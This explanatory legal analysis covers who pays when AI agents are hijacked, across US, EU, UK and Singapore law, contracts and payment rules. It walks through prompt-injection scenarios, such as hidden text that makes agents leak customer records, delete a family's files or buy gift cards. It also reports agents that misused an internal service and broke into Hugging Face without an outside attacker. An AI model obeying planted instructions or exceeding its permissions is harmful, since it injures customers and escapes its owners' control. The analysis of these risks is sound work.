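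Other states make a defendant liable for the whole loss only if its share of the fault reaches a threshold, often 50% or 51%. The retailer's 30% is well below that. But states differ on whether a jury may assign fault to an unidentified person. If the jury could not assign fault to the attacker and kept the same ratio between the companies, the retailer would have 75% of the fault and the builder 25%. The retailer would then be above the threshold and could owe the whole $100,000 instead of $30,000.

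The companies may also have to divide the attacker's $60,000 between themselves. American courts usually do this in proportion to fault. In a 1983 California case, two defendants were 10% and 40% at fault, and a third couldn't pay. The court raised their shares of the damages to 20% and 80%, rejecting an equal split of the shortfall. By the same method, the retailer would pay $75,000 in total and the builder $25,000.

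### Where mock jurors put the blame

These calculations depend on the percentages a jury chooses, and some jurors may want to blame the AI itself. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in an experiment with 199 American participants recruited online. Each participant judged two of four invented cases, which produced 398 records. The cases involved a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost business data.

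Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the AI system, its deployer and its user. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide it again among the other three.

Of the 190 participants who passed a comprehension check in both cases, 69 (36%) blamed the AI in at least one. They blamed it more often when the deployer had also helped cause the harm. The AI received some fault in 40% of the records about the leaked manuscript, but only 10% of those about the weight-loss plan.

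When the AI was no longer an option, its share often went to somebody other than the deployer. Three participants who judged the manuscript case began with identical answers:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Participant A, without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Participant B, without the AI | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
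| Participant C, without the AI | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Participant A gave the AI's whole share to the deployer. Participant B raised everyone's share in proportion. Participant C blamed the victim and the user more than before, and the deployer less.

Participant A assumed that the deployer should absorb all of the AI's fault. By that standard, some of the fault moved to the victim or the user in 73% of the 97 records that blamed the AI. The figure falls to 27% if a proportional increase like participant B's is acceptable. The higher figure depends on the view that a deployer should answer for everything its AI does. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues offer arguments for that view but don't fully commit to it.

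Such changes can be expensive. On a $100,000 loss, participant C's answer would cost the victim $25,000 in most states, and participant A's would cost $10,000. In the few states that still bar any claim by a victim who was partly at fault, the victim would recover nothing under either answer.

The researchers also told some participants about rules under which a small change in fault has a large effect on payment, such as joint and several liability. Participants changed their answers enough to trigger that effect in only 10 of 258 records, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that learned only about rules under which payment changes gradually with fault. Those who explained such a change cited the facts of the case and never mentioned the money.

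Nguyen, Xu and colleagues conclude that lawmakers could adopt joint and several liability for parties that carelessly deploy or use generative AI, without much risk that jurors would invent fault to make a rich company pay. That rule would help victims when blame shifts to a user who can't pay, but not when it shifts only to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 records.

All four scenarios concern unintentional torts, and participants could not assign fault to an outside attacker. In a hijack, some of the blame for the AI might go to the attacker instead. The participants also answered alone, while real jurors deliberate together.

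The effect on the forty customers might also be smaller because the user of the retailer's agent is the retailer's employee, and an employer generally has to pay for an employee's carelessness at work. In a Pennsylvania case that the paper cites, the jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer, and the court added the two shares together. Blaming the support employee would be unfair to her, but it probably wouldn't reduce what the customers could collect.

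### New state rules on AI and fault

California's ban on the defense that an AI caused harm autonomously, section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, began as Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316).

According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), no defendant had used this defense successfully. The analysis cites one failed attempt. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay him about $812.

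Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared the bill would stop companies from presenting any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The final text leaves every other defense open, which resolves most of this concern.

The law therefore changes little after a hijack. The retailer can't argue that its agent acted alone, but it can still argue that a criminal manipulated the agent or that the builder's harness was defective. Customers still have to prove negligence or some other claim. The law matters more when an agent misbehaves without an attacker, because the company has nobody else to blame.

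The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) divides fault between AI developers and deployers, but only for claims of unlawful discrimination in important decisions, such as those about jobs or education. It applies to automated decisions made from January 1, 2027. Developers and deployers are liable according to their relative fault, and the law creates no new joint and several liability. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, advertised, configured or otherwise agreed to.

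This law doesn't cover the leak of the forty records. It could cover a hijack if, for example, planted text made a hiring agent reject applicants of one religion. Even then, the rule mentions only developers and deployers, so it doesn't set out how to treat the attacker's share.

### Why computer-crime law fits the attacker better than the owner

The attacker has probably committed a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. According to *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), the Act covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information, who gain such access to commit fraud, or who knowingly send code and intentionally cause damage with it.

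Someone who plants an instruction to steal customer records and then defrauds the customers seems to fit the first two descriptions. The attacker might argue that the retailer's own agent searched the database and had permission to do so. A court would have to decide whether steering an authorized agent counts as unauthorized access. The provision on damage fits an instruction to delete files better than one to copy records, because the Act defines damage as harm to the integrity or availability of data, and copying harms neither.

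The Act is hard to apply to the agent's owner. The retailer was entitled to let its agent search its own database, so it did not access anything without authorization. If a hijacked agent broke into another company's server, the access would be unauthorized, but the retailer would not have intended it.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that the Act could reach a company that recklessly tests a hacking agent with its safeguards off. They cite a provision that covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorization and recklessly cause damage. But that provision requires the access to be intentional, even when the damage is only reckless.

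They also cite two court cases. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-replicating program had spread across a network without further direction from him. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a court allowed a claim over a remote software update that had allegedly damaged a car's system. In both cases, the defendant had deliberately sent out the software. The cases might therefore help a plaintiff suing a company that set an agent to hack, although the company would reply that it had authorized attacks only on test systems. They don't help much against a retailer if a stranger took over its support agent.

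Victims can also sue under the Act, but not for negligent design of software, which is the most natural complaint against the agent's builder. Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, directs the Attorney General to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. Prosecutors still have to prove the same things, though the order can change which cases they pursue.

### Lawsuits and inquiries over agent intrusions

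The most prominent American legal actions over agent intrusions in 2026 concern the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents acted without any outside hijacker.

The first official response was an August 3 letter to OpenAI from fifteen state attorneys general (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They told the company to preserve its evidence and to stop similar tests until it could show it could run them safely. They also warned that it might have violated consumer-protection and privacy laws.

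On September 29, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in a California state court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the suit relies on California's computer-crime law, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone else to do so. The suit also cites AB 316 to stop OpenAI from blaming its agents. OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit.

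AB 316 doesn't remove the need to prove knowledge, so the case may depend on what OpenAI's staff knew. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that the nonprofit accuses OpenAI of knowing that its agents were out of control. OpenAI's staff found agents misusing an internal service in the weeks before the attack, but that doesn't by itself show they knew the agents would break into another company.

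California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. He claims that its testing created a public nuisance and that it misled the public about safety, in violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law. As Xinhua reports in *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, repayment of improper gains, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

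OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also said that OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. The complaint disputes that OpenAI cooperated, accusing it of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted documents (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

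Florida's suit concerns ChatGPT's effects on its users, and the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity concerns a shopping assistant that was doing what its users had asked, so these two disputes are also not about hijacking.

These cases may help settle how AB 316 works and how much a company must do after it sees warning signs. They are less likely to settle who pays after a hijack, because none of them requires a court to decide how much an attacker's crime reduces a careless company's liability.

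## Liability and duties in European law

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes the manufacturer of a defective product fully liable for some kinds of harm, even if a criminal exploited the defect. But the Directive doesn't cover data leaks or purely financial losses, so the retailer's forty customers would have to rely mainly on data protection law.

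### Products and manufacturers

The Directive makes manufacturers liable without fault, so an injured person has to prove only the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. The rules cover products placed on the EU market after December 8, 2026. The original text gave December 9, but the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date in May. A 1985 directive still governs older products, but a substantially modified product counts as new, even if the modification is a software update. An older agent could therefore come under the new rules after a major update.

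Software is a product under the Directive, whether it runs on the buyer's computer or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. In American claims, it is still in doubt whether software is a product. The Directive does not treat information as a product, so it does not cover a web page with a planted instruction. It may also not cover a skill that contains only written guidance.

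A company that sells another firm's agent under its own brand also counts as a manufacturer, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) warns. So does a company that develops an agent for its own use. A retailer that buys an agent and only configures it usually doesn't count as one, so the Directive mostly affects developers, while deployers fall mainly under other laws.

The model is probably a component of the agent. If a defect in the model made the agent defective, the injured person can claim the full loss from either the model developer or the agent's builder. The model developer can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the agent's design, for example from a harness that passes invisible text to the model.

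The builder is responsible for other companies' components only if it integrated them or consented to their use, and allowing users to add connectors does not count as consent. Someone who installs a poisoned connector from a marketplace may therefore have a claim only against the connector's maker, unless the agent handled connectors unsafely. The Directive excludes free, open-source software developed outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

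### When a vulnerable agent is defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the maker presented the product, how people will foreseeably use it, what other products it will connect to, and any cybersecurity requirements that affect safety. A security vulnerability alone can make a product defective.

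As in American law, the claim that a complete agent is defective is stronger than the claim that its model is. The public may not be entitled to expect a model to always resist planted instructions, but it could reasonably expect an agent advertised for handling files to ask before deleting them. Announcing that prompt injection may never be solved wouldn't protect the maker, because under the Directive's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles) a warning alone does not make an otherwise defective product safe.

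A product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so an injured person couldn't win just by showing that a newer model resists planted text better.

Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. They lose this defense if the defect comes from software under their control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. The Directive doesn't require anyone to issue updates, but a manufacturer that knows of a new attack and leaves its agent exposed may have to pay for the damage. If the owner failed to install an available update, the manufacturer may owe less or nothing. This will rarely help makers of hosted agents, because they install the updates themselves.

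Another defense covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. It shouldn't work for indirect prompt injection in general, which researchers described in 2023. The lack of a fix doesn't matter, because the defense depends on whether the defect could be discovered. A manufacturer would have a better argument if the defect were a well-hidden backdoor in a model's training data.

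### Why the attacker's share doesn't matter

Article 13 bars courts from reducing a manufacturer's liability on the ground that a third party also contributed to the damage. The European Parliament and Council give the example of a third party who exploits a product's cybersecurity vulnerability.

Suppose an attacker hijacks a home agent and turns off the heating, and burst pipes cause €100,000 of damage. In an American state with several liability, a jury might assign 10% of the fault to the agent's builder, which would then owe only €10,000. Under the Directive, the builder of a defective agent would owe the homeowner the full €100,000, however malicious the attacker was. The builder could then try to recover money from the attacker or other liable companies.

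The rule applies only once the claimant has established a defect. A manufacturer therefore has much more reason to argue that its agent was as safe as people could expect than to argue about the attacker's share of the blame. A court can still reduce the compensation if the injured person was careless.

### Evidence and presumptions

A homeowner rarely has the agent's full trace. Under Article 9, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds once the claimant has made a plausible case. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. It can also order the manufacturer to present technical evidence in an understandable form, which may mean compiling new documents from its records.

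A court must presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose evidence that it has to disclose.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage. This includes lacking a logging function that the law requires.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes.

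If the defect is established and typically causes this kind of damage, the court must also presume the causal link. In technically complex cases, claimants who face excessive difficulty proving their case need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. They don't have to explain how the AI system works. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

Article 9 covers only evidence at the manufacturer's disposal, so a company that deleted its logs before anyone complained may have nothing to disclose. Unless another law required the company to keep them, the claimant would probably have to rely on the rule for complex cases.

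### Excluded losses and uneven national laws

Only individuals, not companies, can claim under the Directive. They can recover for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The Directive excludes damage to the product itself, to property used only for work, and to data used for professional purposes, even if the owner also uses it privately. Privacy violations, discrimination and purely financial losses are not by themselves grounds for a claim.

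EU countries must write these rules into national law by December 9, 2026. With less than four months left, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany's parliament has since passed its law (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). If a country misses the deadline, claimants there generally can't enforce the Directive directly against a private company. Its courts must interpret existing law to match the Directive as far as possible, but where they can't, they may have to apply the old rules.

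National laws also differ in some respects. Finland, for example, holds manufacturers liable even for undiscoverable defects, and Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals may make it easier to use the presumptions for complex cases. The Directive doesn't expressly allow countries to change the threshold for using these presumptions, so courts may have to decide whether such changes are allowed.

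People can still sue under national law for losses that the Directive excludes, but they often have to prove fault. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have helped claimants get evidence and let courts presume some causal links. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. In October 2026, the European Parliament split over reviving it, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules, while Arba Kokalari, a Swedish center-right member, argued that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook.

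### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act sets out the precautions companies must take, but gives victims no right to compensation. Most of its security duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education or certain regulated products. The retailer's support agent would probably not qualify, but it might if the retailer used it to screen job applicants. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a disclaimer alone would not be enough if the provider's other materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

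In the Act, the provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name.

| Duty | Who has it | Which systems |
|---|---|---|
| Make the system resilient against outsiders who exploit its vulnerabilities (Article 15) | Provider | High-risk |
| Build in automatic logging (Article 12) | Provider | High-risk |
| Keep the logs under its control for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26) | Provider and deployer | High-risk |
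| Follow the instructions, assign human oversight and monitor the system (Article 26) | Deployer | High-risk |
| Report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days (Article 73) | Provider | High-risk |
| Test the model against attack, reduce systemic risks, secure the model and report serious incidents (Article 55) | Model developer | The most capable general-purpose models |

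Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider has ten days to report a death and two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must inform the provider immediately.

The high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them in an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since July 27, 2026. As Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains, they now start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring tools, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Reporting under Article 73 will in practice start on the same dates, because the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply until then. Until these duties take effect, an injured person can't use a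 breach of them to raise a presumption of defect under the Product Liability Directive. Article 55 has applied since August 2025.

Some reporting duties already cover ordinary software. Since September 11, 2026, a separate law, the Cyber Resilience Act, has required manufacturers to report any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). The final report is due 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available, so a partial defense against prompt injection could start the 14-day period even though no complete fix exists.

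The Commission may soon enforce the AI Act's duties for model developers. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes the first test of this enforcement, which concerns agent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. By early December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. No outsider had hijacked the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so this case may show little about how the Act applies to a hijack.

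### The gap in deployers' duties

Gardhouse and her coauthors argue that the Act is poorly suited to hijacked agents. Article 15 lists corrupted training data, tampered model components and deceptive inputs as examples of attacks. These attacks happen at particular points, they argue, while a hijacked agent can do harm through a long series of actions that each look harmless.

Gardhouse and colleagues find deployers' duties weaker still. A deployer of a high-risk system must take measures to follow the provider's instructions, but they conclude that the Act doesn't require the deployer to "anticipate or mitigate novel malicious applications", including hijacks. This worries them because the deployer chooses the agent's tools, permissions and surroundings, and may have the most control over what the agent can do.

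The criticism of deployers' duties is more convincing. Article 15 mentions inputs designed to make a model err, which seems to describe a hidden paragraph, and its list isn't exhaustive. Deployers have no comparable rule. A provider can partly fill the gap by including limits on permissions in its instructions, which the deployer must follow. But the provider decides how strict those limits are, and might prefer looser limits that make its product look more capable.

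Data protection law would still require the retailer to secure the customers' records, whether or not the agent is high-risk. The gap is therefore widest when an attacker uses a hijacked agent to cause harm that doesn't involve personal data, for example by placing false orders with a supplier.

### When a hijacked agent leaks personal data

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organization that decides why and how to use personal data is a controller, and one that handles the data on a controller's behalf is a processor. The retailer is the controller of its customers' records. The firm that hosts its support agent is normally a processor, and the company that runs the model is often a further processor working for that firm. Either company becomes a controller for anything it does for its own purposes, such as training a model on the customers' emails. A hijack shouldn't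 change these roles, since neither company chose the attacker's purpose.

Sending forty customers' records to a stranger is a personal data breach, whether a hidden paragraph or a mistyped address caused it. The retailer therefore can't wait for the forensic investigation to finish before it responds. A processor that discovers the breach must tell the retailer without undue delay. The retailer must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It can supply the details in stages. If the risk is high, it must also tell the customers. The risk is probably high here, because a fraudster could use the customers' names, addresses and payment histories to impersonate the retailer.

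Controllers and processors must both take security measures appropriate to the risk. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this duty in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), after hackers broke into Bulgaria's tax agency and published data on millions of people. The court held that a successful attack doesn't by itself prove that security was inadequate. But the agency had to prove that its measures were appropriate, and couldn't escape liability merely because criminals had caused the damage.

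The retailer would have trouble proving that its security was appropriate, because its agent had such broad permissions. The GDPR also requires controllers to use only necessary data, and handling one late refund did not require forty payment histories.

Under the GDPR, a company with inadequate security can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum doubles if the company has violated the regulation's basic principles, which include confidentiality. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the Court of Justice held that authorities can impose fines only for intentional or negligent violations. A company can therefore be fined for negligent security even when an attacker caused the breach, but it should avoid a fine if it was careful and the attack was new.

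Customers can also claim compensation, including for money lost to fraud. In the Bulgarian case, the court held that even a well-founded fear of misuse can be compensable harm. In *MediaMarktSaturn* (2024), shop staff gave a customer's papers to the wrong person, who returned them without reading them, and the court held that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse is not enough.

Under the GDPR, if the retailer and its processor are both responsible for the damage, each is liable to the customers for all of it and can then recover the other's share. A processor is liable only if it broke its own GDPR duties or ignored the retailer's lawful instructions. The GDPR therefore protects the forty customers better than the Product Liability Directive does, and they avoid the American doubts about recovering purely financial loss.

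### One family's deleted files

Suppose a family in Germany buys a newly released agent in late December 2026 to organize the files on their home computer. A school newsletter contains hidden text that instructs the agent to delete the folder it is sorting. The agent deletes the family's photos and the accounts of the mother's translation business. The family has no backup. A recovery firm charges €1,500 to restore most of the photos and €500 to restore the accounts, and the mother loses €4,000 in work.

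Under the Product Liability Directive, the family would claim against the agent's builder, or against its importer if the builder is outside the EU. They could argue that people are entitled to expect a file organizer not to erase a folder because of an instruction in a newsletter. They could also argue that the deletion was an obvious malfunction, which would create a presumption of defect. The attacker's crime wouldn't reduce the builder's liability. But if the mother had turned off a confirmation step, the builder could argue that she was partly at fault.

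| Loss | Product Liability Directive | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| €1,500 to recover the photos | Covered if the agent was defective | Possible if the builder handled the photos and its security was inadequate |
| €500 to recover the accounts | Excluded as professional data | Possible on the same conditions, if the loss concerns her own personal data |
| €4,000 in lost work | Excluded, because it results from losing professional data | Possible on the same conditions, but harder to prove |
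| Distress over photos lost for good | Only if national law compensates it | Possible on the same conditions as for the photos |

The GDPR doesn't impose duties on the family for purely household use of their own files. It can still apply to the builder if the agent sends the files to the builder's servers. Both destroying and leaking personal data can be breaches. But if the agent and its model run entirely on the family's computer, the builder may handle none of their data, in which case the GDPR would give the family no claim against the builder.

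The AI Act adds little, because a home file organizer is unlikely to be high-risk and so the Act's logging duties probably wouldn't apply to it, even after 2027. The family aren't deployers under the Act, because they use the agent privately. To find out what happened, they would depend on records that the builder had chosen to keep and that a court could order it to disclose.

### Britain and Singapore

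British product liability law still follows the older European model. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers "goods", and it is doubtful that this includes software supplied on its own. Northern Ireland is an exception, because it must also adopt the new EU rules by December 9, 2026, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*.

If the family lived in England, they would have a better claim under section 46 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015. That section covers digital content that damages a consumer's device or other digital content, such as the photos. The seller must repair the damage or pay compensation, but only if reasonable care and skill would have prevented it. Their claim would depend on whether a careful seller would have supplied an agent that could delete a folder without asking.

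Britain's data protection law remains close to the GDPR, and a criminal's involvement does not excuse an organisation under it either. In 2025 the Information Commissioner's Office fined Advanced, a software company that acted as a data processor for health services, £3.07 million after hackers entered its systems through an account without multi-factor authentication.

Criminal law would apply more easily to the attacker than to a careless company. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the basic offense under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires intent to gain unauthorized access. The law firm sees a possible gap if somebody negligently or recklessly releases an agent that then breaks into other systems.

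Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority released guidance specifically for agents in January 2026. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* advises organizations to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data before they deploy it. It also recommends making named people accountable, testing and monitoring agents, and training users. The framework addresses the retailer's main mistake more directly than the AI Act's rules for deployers do.

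The framework is voluntary and gives victims no new right to compensation, although organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. Singapore has no general law that makes manufacturers liable for defective products regardless of fault, so a family there would have to claim for breach of contract or negligence. They could cite the framework as evidence of the precautions a reasonable company would take, but a court wouldn't have to accept it as the standard.

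## Contracts, payment rules and insurance

Contracts and insurance can change who ends up paying after a court divides a loss. Suppose a California court makes the retailer bear $75,000 of the forty customers' $100,000 loss and the agent's builder $25,000. If the retailer has agreed to cover claims against the builder (an indemnity), it has to reimburse the $25,000 and so bears the whole loss. Its insurer might then repay some of that, depending on how the policy treats hackers and AI. Payment rules can also require a bank to refund a customer before anyone has established fault.

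### What developers put in their terms

Large customers can negotiate, but many businesses accept a developer's published terms. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, make users responsible for what its agents do on their behalf, including purchases. Users must also set appropriate limits and review the agents' actions. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make a business responsible for all activity under its account. Microsoft makes customers responsible for the design and use of any agent they build with its AI services.

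Neither OpenAI's service terms nor Anthropic's commercial terms mention prompt injection, so a hijacked agent falls under the same general rules as any other. A user could argue that an agent obeying an attacker is no longer acting on the user's behalf. Courts often read an unclear term against the company that wrote it. Anthropic tries to prevent this by stating in its terms that neither side counts as the drafter.

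OpenAI limits its liability in a separate business agreement. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, an archive record of the version dated January 1, 2026, reports a cap equal to what the customer paid over the past twelve months.

| Terms for businesses | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on what the developer owes the customer | 12 months' payments | 12 months' fees | Set in the customer's licensing agreement |
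| Outsiders' claims over AI output that the developer covers | Intellectual property only | Intellectual property only | Intellectual property only |
| Outsiders' claims that the customer covers | Claims about its own applications (May 2025 version) | Claims related to its inputs or to prohibited uses | Claims from uses where a failure could injure people or damage property |

Suppose the builder runs its support agent on an Anthropic model and pays $30,000 a year. If a weakness in the model costs it $200,000, the builder can recover at most $30,000, even if it proves negligence or a defective product. It can't recover lost profits or lost data at all. For features still in testing, such as the newest agent features, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* lower the cap to $1,000 or twelve months' fees, whichever is less.

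The indemnities matter more than the caps if outsiders sue. Anthropic's indemnity covers claims that its service violated somebody's intellectual property, so it wouldn't help the builder after a leak. The builder has to defend Anthropic against claims related to the builder's "inputs", meaning whatever the builder or its users submit to the model. The email with the hidden paragraph was arguably an input, because the builder's harness submitted it. If the forty customers sued Anthropic, Anthropic could demand that the builder pay for its defense and any judgment. The cap doesn't apply to this obligation, so the builder could owe Anthropic far more than Anthropic could owe the builder over the same email.

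Microsoft requires a customer whose application could cause death, injury or physical damage if the service failed to cover the resulting claims without limit, even if Microsoft was negligent. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) lists a November clarification of its terms on responsible AI use, but no change to this indemnity.

Consumers get less protection under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which makes users responsible for all of the agent's actions and caps the company's liability at six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater.

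The law overrides some of these terms. California law governs Anthropic's contracts with most businesses outside Europe, and it doesn't let a company limit its liability for harm it causes willfully. That rule will rarely help after a hijack, because the developer didn't intend the harm. In Europe, Article 15 of the new Product Liability Directive bars manufacturers from limiting by contract what they owe an injured person, so a $100 cap would not reduce a valid claim for a family's deleted photos.

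### Why the terms don't bind a stranger

A contract generally binds only those who agreed to it. Anthropic's terms bind the two parties and their successors, and the forty customers are neither. The customers can sue the retailer, the builder and the model developer for their whole loss, and the liability caps in the contracts among those three don't limit what the customers can claim. But the customers may have accepted the retailer's own terms when they opened their accounts, and those terms could require arbitration or limit what the retailer owes them.

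An indemnity doesn't block a stranger's claim either. If a court orders the developer to pay, the developer must pay and then seek the money from its customer. If that customer is a small builder with no assets, the developer bears the loss. Developers therefore have a reason to care about security even when their contracts assign every loss to somebody else.

### An unwanted payment under American law

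Suppose a woman gives a shopping agent her debit card details and asks it to buy running shoes for up to $120. A hidden instruction on a review page makes the agent buy a $400 gift card and send the code to an attacker. She wants her bank to refund the money.

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its main rule, Regulation E, protect consumers against unauthorized transfers from their bank accounts. A transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit. But if the consumer gave someone her card, that person's transfers count as authorized until she tells the bank otherwise. According to the official commentary, someone who lends a card to a relative must pay even if the relative spends more than they agreed.

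The definition assumes a person initiates every transfer, and a software agent isn't a person. The bank could defeat her claim by arguing either that she initiated the payment herself, because the agent was her tool, or that the company running the agent initiated it and she had given that company her card.

Her best reply is that the attacker initiated the payment by taking control of her agent. She gave the attacker neither authority nor her card, and she got nothing for her money. The commentary partly supports her because it treats a transfer as unauthorized if a thief obtained the card details from the consumer by fraud. But this attacker never had the details and only controlled software that had them. The case also resembles a fraudster persuading a person to send money herself, and banks generally treat such payments as authorized.

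Her reading fits the purpose of the Act better, but no settled rule makes a bank accept it. The CBA, an American banking trade body, says it is uncertain how existing consumer protections apply to agent payments. Under the Act, however, the bank has to prove in a lawsuit that the transfer was authorized. If she wins and she reported the payment promptly, she will usually owe no more than $50. Carelessness doesn't raise that limit, and no contract can waive her rights under the Act. OpenAI's rule that users are responsible for their agents' purchases therefore can't remove her claim against the bank, although the bank might cite it as evidence that she gave the agent authority.

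Without an attacker, her claim is much weaker. If the agent misread a page and bought the gift card by mistake, nobody else initiated the payment, and she still faces the bank's two arguments. Her refund could therefore depend on a trace that shows the hidden instruction.

Credit cards fall under a separate law, which limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50. A charge doesn't count as unauthorized if whoever made it had even "apparent" authority, meaning that the cardholder's conduct made the authority look real. A shop that receives a valid card from a recognized shopping agent could argue that the agent had this authority. Cardholders can also dispute charges for goods they never accepted or received.

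The Electronic Fund Transfer Act doesn't protect business accounts, and how far it covers cryptocurrency is unclear. Wallet companies' terms put the loss on the user. Circle's *Agent Platform Terms of Use* make users responsible for everything their agents do or fail to do on its platform. ConductAtlas reports that the terms of MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet, likewise make users responsible for unauthorized transactions and security breaches by agents using their credentials, although British and European consumers keep their statutory rights.

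### The same payment in Europe

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. A customer who tells an AI agent to buy shoes has not obviously consented to a €400 gift card. The bank must refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day, unless it has reason to suspect the customer of fraud. The bank's record that somebody used the customer's card does not by itself prove that the customer authorized the payment.

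Who bears the loss depends largely on how the agent paid. Online payments normally require two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a registered phone, and the approval must be tied to a specific amount and payee. If the customer approved €400 to the gift card seller in her banking app, she will struggle to show that she didn't consent. If the bank required no such check, she owes nothing unless she acted fraudulently. The hardest case is where she let the agent read her passcodes and it completed the check itself. The bank could then argue that she was grossly negligent with her credentials, and if she was, she would bear the whole loss.

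A customer may also have a claim if the payment counts as authorized. If the shop initiated the card payment and her authorization didn't state the exact amount, she has eight weeks to claim a refund when the charge is more than she could reasonably have expected. This rule seems well suited to shopping agents, since a customer who set a limit of €120 had no reason to expect a charge of €400. But it doesn't cover a fraudulent purchase within her limit, such as one for €110.

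EU lawmakers reached a provisional deal in November 2025 on a regulation to replace most of these rules, but it doesn't yet apply. It would make banks refund customers deceived by fraudsters who impersonate the bank. That refund rule wouldn't cover a payment caused by an instruction hidden in a review page, because nobody has impersonated the bank.

### What signed mandates prove

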